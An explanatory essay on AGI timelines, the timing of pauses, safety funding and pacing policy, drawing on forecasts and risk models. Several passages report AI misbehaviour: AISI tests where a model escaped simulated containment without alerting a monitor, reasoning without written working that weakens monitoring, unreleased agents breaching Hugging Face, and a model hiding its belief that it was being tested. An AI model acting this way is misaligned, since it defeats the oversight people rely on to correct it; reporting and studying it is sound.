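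Cotra expects companies to spend too little on safety because of competition. A company that moved half its AI labour to safety might fall behind a rival that didn't. Wiblin suggested that companies could all agree to devote half their computing power to safety, so that none would fall behind. Cotra thought such a contract would probably run into antitrust law. The government could require it instead, but officials would need enough expertise to decide what counts as safety research, and a company could label a lot of ordinary work that way. She would prefer companies to raise the share devoted to safety steadily as AI improves, because large organisations find sudden changes difficult.

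People may also lose some of their ability to see what AI is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this ability monitorability, meaning how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence whether it is working as intended. Today's models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and a second AI can read it and raise an alarm.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how this kind of oversight might weaken. Its follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), reported results from AISI's tests of frontier models. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

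A monitor has less to read when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong maths competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model tested solved only 6-minute problems.

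AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated isolated environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The result shows a worrying trend in a deliberately easy test, but it doesn't measure how often a model would try to escape from a real company.

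AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight is especially important while alignment remains unsolved. Oversight also affects how much people can gain from AI labour. If monitorability keeps declining, a company with three years for safety work might have far more AIs doing research in the third year than in the first, but less reason to trust them.

Reading a model's reasoning can still be useful, provided people do it. Henry quotes OpenAI's finding that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the monitor wasn't running on that test.

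### Planning for the next 18 months

Some researchers are already choosing work that should be useful soon. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, used to aim mainly to explain them completely. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

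Eighteen months of work starting in December 2026 would end in June 2028. Under the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, some of this work could easily arrive after AGI, though it could still be useful if the point of no return came later. A five-year project that began today would finish at the end of 2031. It would help only if AGI came later than the forecast suggests or if several years remained between AGI and the point of no return.

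The team changed direction mostly because of present-day problems. Models have attacked real systems, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also expects people to learn less from models' written reasoning as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Fully explaining a neural network has also proved difficult, so the team might have changed direction even if it had decades. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

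One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one AI model to put the activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. If the reconstruction is accurate, the words must contain much of the information in the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

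People would need that kind of information to judge whether newer models are safer or only behave better in tests. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true or complete. Anthropic uses tools like this in monitors for its deployed models, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A team that plans for 18 months gives up some discoveries that would take ten years. Under Cotra's plan this is a smaller loss, because AI may later do much of that research quickly, particularly where it resembles ordinary machine learning. She recommends that people specialise now in the work that will be hardest to speed up with AI. For example, building a warehouse and filling it with protective equipment would take a long time even if AI had designed everything in it.

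## Would delaying AGI, or slowing what follows it, reduce the total risk?

Delaying AGI or slowing the progress from AGI to superintelligence could give people more time for safety work. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031. Delaying AGI by five years would move those dates to 2035 and 2036. Slowing only the later progress by five years would also move superintelligence to 2036, but AGI would still arrive in 2030, so the world would have AGI for six years before superintelligence instead of one.

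Researchers would probably make faster progress on safety in those six years if they had an AGI to study and to help them. But other people would have AGI too, and could use it to build weapons or fight over who controls it.

### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. For example, the longer people go without a defence against asteroids, the more likely one is to hit them. Transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another, such as by building the first superintelligence, and people face it only once. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called the second kind "step risk" in his book *Superintelligence*. Toby Ord later called it transition risk.

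Delaying superintelligence usually means accepting more state risk in return for less transition risk. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and that after a delay of *L* years safety work would have reduced this to 0.2 × e^(−*L*/10). Suppose also that state risk is 1% a year until superintelligence arrives, and that a safe superintelligence would then end it. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the transition, so

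total risk = 1 − 0.99^*L* × (1 − 0.2 × e^(−*L*/10)).

| Delay | Transition risk | State risk during the delay | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 years | 16.4% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| 8 years | 9.0% | 7.7% | 16.0% |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 18.2% | 20.4% |

The best delay is about 8 years, and a 20-year delay is slightly worse than none. Any delay between 4 and 12 years keeps the total risk below 17%, so missing the best date by a few years would add little risk.

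These numbers are purely illustrative, and the best delay moves a long way when they change:

| Change to the example | Best delay | Total risk with that delay |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 years | 16.0% |
| State risk is 0.1% a year | 30 years | 3.9% |
| State risk is 2% a year | 2 years | 19.7% |
| State risk is 3% a year | None | 20.0% |
| Transition risk falls twice as fast | 7 years | 11.4% |
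| Transition risk falls half as fast | 3.5 years | 19.7% |

Faster safety progress shortens the best delay a little because the work is finished sooner, but slower safety progress also shortens it because each year of waiting achieves less.

### If only existential risks count

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimated these rates for the real world. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about 1 percentage point. At that rate, researchers would need about 50 years to solve the problem. He expected progress to be roughly steady because, although the easy ideas would run out, more researchers would join and they would be working with AI more like a superintelligence.

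For state risk, McAleese used Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe per century, and natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add about 1 in 10,000. Together these come to about 0.003% a year, so a year of alignment research would remove about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds. If these were the only other dangers, he thought people could delay superintelligence by 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk.

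He considered other dangerous technologies a better reason to hurry. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other man-made risks add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from those technologies if it came first. Developing it last would mean surviving each of them without its help and then facing the risk from AI as well.

But the other risks count against a delay only to the extent that the delay adds to them. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is less than 0.1% a year, so a year of delay would still remove more than ten times as much risk as it added. Hurrying would make sense if alignment research had almost stopped making progress, or if a particularly dangerous technology were about to arrive.

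McAleese included no state risk from AI itself. This is a reasonable simplification for a delay that begins long before AGI, but not for a long period after AGI, when many people could misuse powerful AI. His conclusion also depends on his guess that research removes a percentage point a year.

### If ordinary deaths count too

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a very similar calculation and often concludes that people should wait only months or a few years. He asks what would be best for people alive today, and leaves future generations for another analysis. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

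His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. The model assumes that if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, it will give people the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they will live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

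When Bostrom allows for waiting, the risk at launch falls by a fixed proportion each year, as it does in the worked example. The best delay is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of launching now and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, which he sets at 2.5%, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%. If the value in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

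This formula uses the death rate where the worked example uses state risk. If the starting risk is 20% and falls as in that example, the best delay is about 65 years with a state risk of 0.003% a year, but less than four months with Bostrom's death rates. Much of the difference between his conclusion and McAleese's therefore comes from whether ordinary deaths count as a harm of waiting.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a range of inputs, including these:

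| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay can also change a lot with how people value their lives. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it rises from zero to 29 years if people care 3% less about each successive year. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it returns to zero. If, on top of both, people are moderately averse to gambling with their lives, it becomes 4.4 years.

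### Reach AGI quickly, then pause

Bostrom then distinguishes the wait for AGI from a deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to speed up at the start of the pause, because researchers could test the actual system and use it in their work, and to slow later as the easiest improvements run out.

In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year, which together nearly halve it. At the 5% a year that he assumes before AGI in some scenarios, the same reduction would take almost 13 years. This is why he favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly to AGI and pausing there.

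In one scenario, AGI is five years away and launching it today would carry a 50% risk. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI arrives. If people could also speed up AGI, they should build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than without any speed-up or pause. Even without the speed-up, the launch would have about a 20% chance of killing everyone.

A fixed pause is also worse than one whose length depends on evidence. When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds safety tests to this scenario and leaves the starting risk uncertain, the average pause grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from about 20% to 17%. The tests help only if people are willing to keep waiting when an AI fails one.

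The advantage of a late pause comes from the assumption that safety work would be several times faster after AGI. Nobody has measured how fast it goes before AGI or how fast it would go after. If AGI were good at hiding its intentions, researchers might learn less from studying it than they did from weaker systems.

### Whose lives, and whose decision?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about existential risk, objects that most people don't care only about how long they will live. Many also want humanity to continue, and they would be horrified by a plan that accepted a large chance of killing everyone in return for very long lives. Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

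In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct moral view. He thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it's worth working out what each part implies. The paper's dates rest on that one part, so nobody should treat them as advice about when to launch. Someone who gives much weight to future generations would accept far longer delays, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.

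Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Adding these to the model would make launching less attractive. Commenters also asked why people should rely on superintelligence for longer lives when medicine might provide them. Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would justify waiting longer, but he thinks it has been slow so far.

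Even among people alive today, the best date for AGI varies. An 85-year-old might not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably would. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should, so sharing safety techniques with them might not always reduce existential risk. For example, a technique that cut the risk from 60% to 30% could persuade an elderly head of an AI company to go ahead.

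### Would a late pause hold?

Bostrom describes several ways to pause. The leading company could stop to do safety work until a rival catches up. This would need no new regulator, but he estimates that any lead today is only a few months, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years. A government could impose a longer pause, though it might exempt the military and push the research there. A pause under an international agreement could last longest, but it would need inspections, and some countries might cheat.

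The pressure to end a pause would also be strongest after AGI arrived. A company would own a system that could do almost any office job, its investors would expect the company to sell it, and its government would worry that a rival country was a few months behind.

Some people therefore want to stop much earlier. According to Bostrom's summary of their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, though Bostrom thinks they favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

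Advocates of an earlier ban argue that a late pause is safe only if people can control the AI while they study it. An AI that could deceive its testers might copy itself or sabotage the safety work during the pause. People might also fail to notice that they had reached AGI until AI research had moved well past it. An earlier ban would avoid both problems because the dangerous system wouldn't exist yet.

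Stopping early has drawbacks too. Researchers would have to work without the system they most need to understand. If nothing bad happened, voters might decide that the pause had been pointless and refuse to support another one when it mattered more.

The choice depends on how reliable each pause would be and how fast safety work goes. Suppose transition risk starts at 20%. During a pause before AGI, it falls as e^(−*L*/10), and state risk is 0.1% a year. During a pause after AGI, transition risk falls five times as fast, as e^(−*L*/2), but state risk is 3% a year.

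| Plan | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No delay | 20% |
| 2-year delay before AGI | 16.5% |
| 5-year delay before AGI | 12.6% |
| 2.5-year pause after AGI | 12.6% |
| The same late pause, with a 50% chance that it never happens | 16.3% |

With these invented rates, a late pause is worth about as much as an early delay twice as long. If the pause has only an even chance of happening, it is worth about as much as a reliable two-year delay before AGI. An early delay could also fail to happen, but people could still try again later.

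Slowing down gradually is another option, and leaders at two AI companies now favour it. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He had long thought that investing in safety while competing commercially would be enough. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

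Pachocki also thinks the strongest reason to keep developing AI quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and stop dangerous AI agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). A slowdown that delayed these defences more than it delayed the attackers would increase state risk. Pachocki doesn't think this excuses recklessness. An AI could provide such defences only if people could trust it.

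*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) objects to treating AI risk as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold any back. The same objection applies to any formula in which risk falls simply because time passes. If a company spent a five-year delay building bigger data centres, the delay would add very little safety.

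### Keeping strong models inside the company

Bostrom's late pause requires building AGI without deploying it. In November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating something similar. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some people proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

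The companies can evidently delay a release, since both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Anthropic told Mills that it had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems (Fortune, 2026). A person had to step in at least once on more than half of the tasks that its research agents completed in four to eight hours. While its research needs people this much, OpenAI's leaders could probably halt it by telling their staff to stop.

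But an unreleased model can still do harm. The sources told Mills that the newest models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." One researcher expected AI smarter than people to be able to trick them, and said many current safety methods would then stop working.

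An unreleased model can also do a great deal of work. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If a company lets its best model do AI research, it has deployed the model where it can most shorten the time to superintelligence. Takeoff would continue inside the company even though customers saw a pause.

Because the sources were anonymous and few outsiders can examine the models, it is hard to know how serious the problems are. Still, companies seem much better at holding a model back from sale than at not using it themselves. To lengthen the time between AGI and superintelligence, a pause would have to restrict companies' internal use of AI, particularly for AI research. Internal-only use could also give a few executives abilities that nobody else had, which would make it easier to seize power.

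### What could go wrong during a long pause?

A long pause could let many more people build dangerous AI. Suppose the cost of training a given model halves every year because chips and software improve. A model that costs $10 billion to train today would cost about $39 million after eight years. Thousands of companies and almost every government could then afford it.

McAleese calls the build-up of cheap, powerful computers a hardware overhang. He expects it to worsen competition, since more groups could join the race and the poorer ones might have no safety team. In the worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. He suggests slowing hardware progress too, so that only a few large, visible companies could build the first superintelligence.

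An overhang could also make progress very sudden when the pause ended, because a company could use eight years of improvements in chips and algorithms all at once. Bostrom points out that people would have had no chance to adapt to the weaker AI systems that would normally have come first. A pause that covered chips and algorithms would prevent much of this, but governments would then have to monitor chip factories and researchers as well as large data centres. Bostrom worries that such powerful enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism.

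Rivalry between states could make a pause dangerous. Amodei warns that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. An agreement to pause might stop open research but not secret programmes, and accusations of cheating could bring countries close to war. Bostrom thinks the United States and China could still agree to suspend large training runs temporarily if they were close to building dangerous systems. Inspectors might check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

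These dangers would probably grow as the pause went on, but the worked example holds state risk at 1% a year. If state risk started at 1% and rose by 1 percentage point every year, the best delay would fall from about 8 years to just over one. An agreement that kept state risk from rising could therefore be worth more than one that made the pause longer.

The argument for ending a pause also assumes that a successful transition would make the world much safer. An aligned superintelligence might prevent wars and pandemics, but a government might instead use it to threaten rivals. If state risk would be just as high after the transition, hurrying would not reduce it, and any delay that reduced transition risk would be worthwhile.

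## How should the two timelines shape funding, careers and policy?

Someone who doesn't know when AGI will arrive, or how long afterwards a catastrophe would come, can still compare plans. They can estimate how much good a plan would do in each scenario, multiply that by the scenario's probability, and add up the results:

expected value of a plan = Σ P(scenario) × leverage in that scenario.

Leverage is how much good an effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. Suppose a donor gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2036. An emergency plan for AI companies would be worth 10 units in the early case and 2 in the late case, so its expected value is 6.8. A new research field would take six years to produce anything. If people lose control soon after AGI arrives, the field would be worth nothing in the early case but 20 units in the late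 case, so its expected value is 8. The donor should fund the field even though AGI will probably arrive before it produces any results.

Now suppose that if AGI arrives in 2028, there is an even chance that people will still be able to prevent a catastrophe until 2036. The field would then help in half of the early cases. If it is worth 10 units in those cases, its expected value rises to 11, even though the AGI forecast hasn't changed.

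### Does preparing for an early AGI do more good?

People often argue that work aimed at short timelines has higher leverage, because the risk of takeover is higher if AGI arrives early and few people are working on the problem yet. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, tests this argument by comparing worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

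If AGI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably build it first, and governments will have barely prepared. If it arrives in 2035, China may be ahead, and society will have had another decade to get used to AI. If it arrives in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Taylor and MacAskill expect takeoff to be slower in the later cases. AI can improve software faster than it can build chip factories, so if progress depends on the factories, both AGI and superintelligence will take longer. Early AGI and a short gap after it therefore tend to go together.

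They distinguish two ways of doing good:

- impact from preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover
- impact from improving the future = increase in that value × chance of avoiding takeover.

Preventing a takeover achieves less if the future would go badly anyway. To estimate the value of the future without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed the probabilities of four conditions and multiplied them. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

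| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No war, pandemic or other catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and strike good bargains | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
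| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

In the 2027 case, Taylor guesses that the United States has an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival and, if it does, a 22% chance of a coup. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining that advantage and, if it does, a 50% chance that a tiny group ends up in charge. Together these give about a 24% chance of a coup or rule by a tiny group, and a 76% chance of avoiding both.

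By Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case (0.27 ÷ 0.21), and by MacAskill's it is worth 1.54 times as much. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to cut it by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 case for the earlier date to have higher leverage.

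That comparison leaves out how likely each case is. If the researcher thinks the 2027 case is twice as likely as the 2035 case, the required cuts fall by half, to 0.65 and 0.77 points. For anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which favours 2027, the probabilities could easily matter more than the differences in value.

Forethought published the analysis as a rough research note, and the two of them describe several of their figures as "illegible guesses". They had expected the future to look better the later AGI came, until they considered how much more influence China might have by then. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the 2027 case look best. (There also seems to be a slip in the table, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14.)

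The result also depends on their assumption that nearly all the value lies in reaching one of the best possible futures. Someone satisfied with a future that avoids tyranny and disaster needs only the first two rows, and by those the 2035 case is just 4–6% better than the 2027 case. Taylor and MacAskill think the numbers matter less than the general point that people should consider what happens after they prevent a takeover.

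### Who should prepare for which date?

For work on preventing takeover, Forethought favours preparing for AGI in 2 to 10 years. Experienced researchers and policymakers should give more weight to the early end of that range because they can start at once. Donors should give more weight to the late end, because new projects and newly trained researchers could not absorb tens of billions of dollars by 2027. The resources of the movement that funds much of this work have grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, they would be two to six times as large after eight more years.

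People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover should plan for AGI in ten years or more, because their work matters only if AI doesn't take over. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in the 2027 case and 90% in the 2045 case, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much in the 2045 case.

Ryan Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines. Replying to Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thinks work aimed at short timelines has more leverage, because it is easier to plan for a world like today's and because he expects an early AGI to be more dangerous. Most of this work, he adds, would still be useful if AGI came late. For example, a monitoring tool built for 2028 could still help in 2036. A student whose PhD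 ends in 2031 would finish too late to use it if AGI came in 2028.

Another reader doubted that such work does little harm if AGI comes late. Companies such as Anthropic have argued that powerful AI may come soon and that responsible people should therefore be at the forefront of building it. If AGI was far away, that reasoning may have brought it closer.

Greenblatt and Forethought give almost the same advice to an experienced researcher who works on takeover. They disagree more about how many people should work on something other than takeover. The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously is that much of the work should aim at better futures, and that such work has more leverage if AGI comes late. He doesn't currently agree, but says he is very uncertain.

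Ord wants a portfolio of work that covers both early and later AGI. He thinks governments give far too little attention to the possibility of early AGI, while people who already work on AI risk may be planning too heavily around it. He once thought he had no time to write another book, because it would take about five years to plan, write, publish and influence readers. But he gives only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value.

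Someone who expects AGI sooner can do the same calculation. If there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives before a slow project pays off, the project has to be twice as good as one that works immediately, and if the chance is 80%, it has to be five times as good. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he argues that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact could easily make up for the risk of paying off too late. The project would also need less of an advantage if it could still help between AGI and the point of no return.

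Slow projects can have large effects because they grow. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members donate part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. But many organisations founded with similar hopes never grow, and people choosing a career should consider those too.

If AGI arrived in 2035, the world would have different leaders, and perhaps different leading companies. Ord therefore advises people to rely less on plans that suit only today's politics. He also warns them against making statements that would discredit them if nothing dramatic had happened by then.

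Ord doesn't think each person has to prepare for every possible date. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise in government shouldn't give it up. Governments and the AI safety community as a whole should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible period. He gave Wiblin (2026) the example of a town near a volcano that might erupt in one year or in ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case it has only a year, but it should also start on the earthworks that would divert the lava.

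One reader who criticized Ord thinks the AI safety community hasn't prepared well for an early AGI either. They complained that research on problems other than alignment almost never explains how anyone would solve them in time if AGI came soon.

### Should everyone plan for the year with a 10% chance?

Some campaigners for a global treaty against superintelligence want to set the deadline for preventing catastrophe at the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. Most people plan around the year with a 50% chance. Their argument resembles Turchin's for using 5%.

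The rule suits a safeguard that has to be ready before the first dangerous AI and that nothing else could replace. It is a bad way to choose between projects, because it treats a 10% chance as a certainty. On Ord's forecast, the chance of transformative AI reaches 10% in about 2029, so under the rule he would have to abandon his five-year book, even though the book keeps 80% of its value.

The rule also depends on a short gap between AGI and the point of no return. One of its supporters accepted that AGI might take a couple of years to become superintelligent, but still expected people to pass the point of no return soon after AGI. Someone who expects a ten-year gap should set the deadline by the point of no return instead.

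The choice of milestone matters too. In one version of the argument, the 10% chance of AGI in 2026 was based partly on an online forecast about a system that could, among other things, do well on a school mathematics test and play an old video game. A critic objected that an AI could pass those tests without being dangerous.

### Do better forecasts change what people should do?

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, argues that a good plan shouldn't need revising whenever a forecast moves. She thinks that for at least two years the danger has been close enough to justify a pause. She has seen people drop promising projects that might not have peaked until 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. She also complains that forecasters almost never measure timelines by the opportunities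 people have to act.

Elmore thinks forecasts cause panic and invite people to quibble about dates. One person replied that detailed forecasts have helped persuade governments and others who would otherwise be dealing with many other problems.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares two views of AGI, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039, to calculate the value of better forecasts to a donor. A donor who went from near-certainty in one view to near-certainty in the other, and changed how fast they spent, would raise the probability of a good outcome by about 20–40% in relative terms (from 10% to 12–14%, for example), depending on the direction of the change. Changes in confidence of less than 10 percentage points were worth almost nothing, and even going from 40% to 60% made very little difference.

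Cook's inputs were guesses, but his results support Elmore on small timeline updates and count against her on large ones. A donor who already expected AGI in 2028 can probably ignore a revision to 2027, but one who believed the expert panel's median of 2050 and now finds the 2027 forecast convincing has a lot to change.

Small updates to a timeline can matter more for policy than for spending. A law that takes 18 months to come into force could be too late if AGI arrives a year earlier than expected.

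### How fast should donors spend?

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. The funder can buy research or influence over how companies develop AGI, and whatever it doesn't spend earns a return. The chance of a good outcome depends on how much research and influence exist when AGI arrives. This table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

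| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is of medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

(Cook and Corlouer's text gives slightly different figures in different places for two of the hard cases, so the table gives ranges.)

When safety is hard, the funder has to spend quickly if AGI is near, because investments have no time to grow. If AGI is far away, the funder saves until it has enough money to make a difference, because small sums achieve little.

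If investments return 8% a year, a fund that spends 5% of its money every year keeps growing, while one that spends 30% has a third of its money left after four years. Cook and Corlouer estimated that people funding work on AI risk were spending at most 3% of their money a year, which was too little in every case they considered.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is coming soon. Its author says the model is wrong. Because the two models differ so much, donors should probably trust the direction of the results (faster spending if AGI is closer) more than any particular percentage.

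In one version of the model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the period of greatest effort begins after the most likely year for AGI. This can make sense if AGI may well come much later than that year and resources are growing quickly in the meantime.

Cook and Corlouer also found that if the funder learned AGI was a year away and could spend 20% of its money in that year, it would do 56% better than with no warning. Their model assumes that money has no use after AGI arrives, but donors might then be able to hire AI workers for safety research, which Forethought expects to absorb far more money than hiring people does. A donor who expects AGI in 2028 and a point of no return in 2034 should therefore keep more in reserve than the table suggests.

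Saving also has risks. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation among the funders with a crucial role, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt the following month. Much of today's money for AI safety comes from investments in AI companies, and Forethought expects those investments to do best if AGI comes soon. Donors might then be richest when they have the least time to spend the money. If AGI takes longer, a crash could leave them with much less.

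### Which policies need a head start?

Governments could introduce some policies almost immediately. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research deliberately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week later, sets out four ways to do it within the United States:

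| Rule | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| Companies use all their computing power to serve customers, which leaves none for training new models | Almost nothing |
| At least 70% of computing power serves customers, and about 25% goes to safety research that companies must publish | Auditors inside the companies, and rules about what they must publish |
| Companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors who can tell when a model is doing AI research |
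| Each company keeps its risk of existential catastrophe below a limit, such as 1% a month | Skilled assessors, and a method that people trust |

The first rule could start now, but it would stop useful progress along with dangerous progress. The second adds most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. The third slows progress more at high levels of capability, so it does more to lengthen the time between AGI and superintelligence.

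The AI Futures Project thinks the fourth would be best if the government did it well, because companies could move faster whenever they had good evidence of safety. But 1% a month is a high limit. Three companies each running that risk would together have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. The group knows this, and in its example a takeoff at full speed carries a 75% risk.

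All the authors are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone, but they disagree about whether to start now. They agree that the government should try a mild version immediately, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for safety, so that auditors and officials can learn how to run it.

The group estimates that the United States, acting alone, could gain about a year before China caught up. An international agreement could gain years or even decades, but needs much more preparation. The group had described such an agreement in July, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, which the group offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

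Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones, and move the chips to data centres that both sides could inspect. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best humans and use it for several years to work on alignment. The technology for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to get ready.

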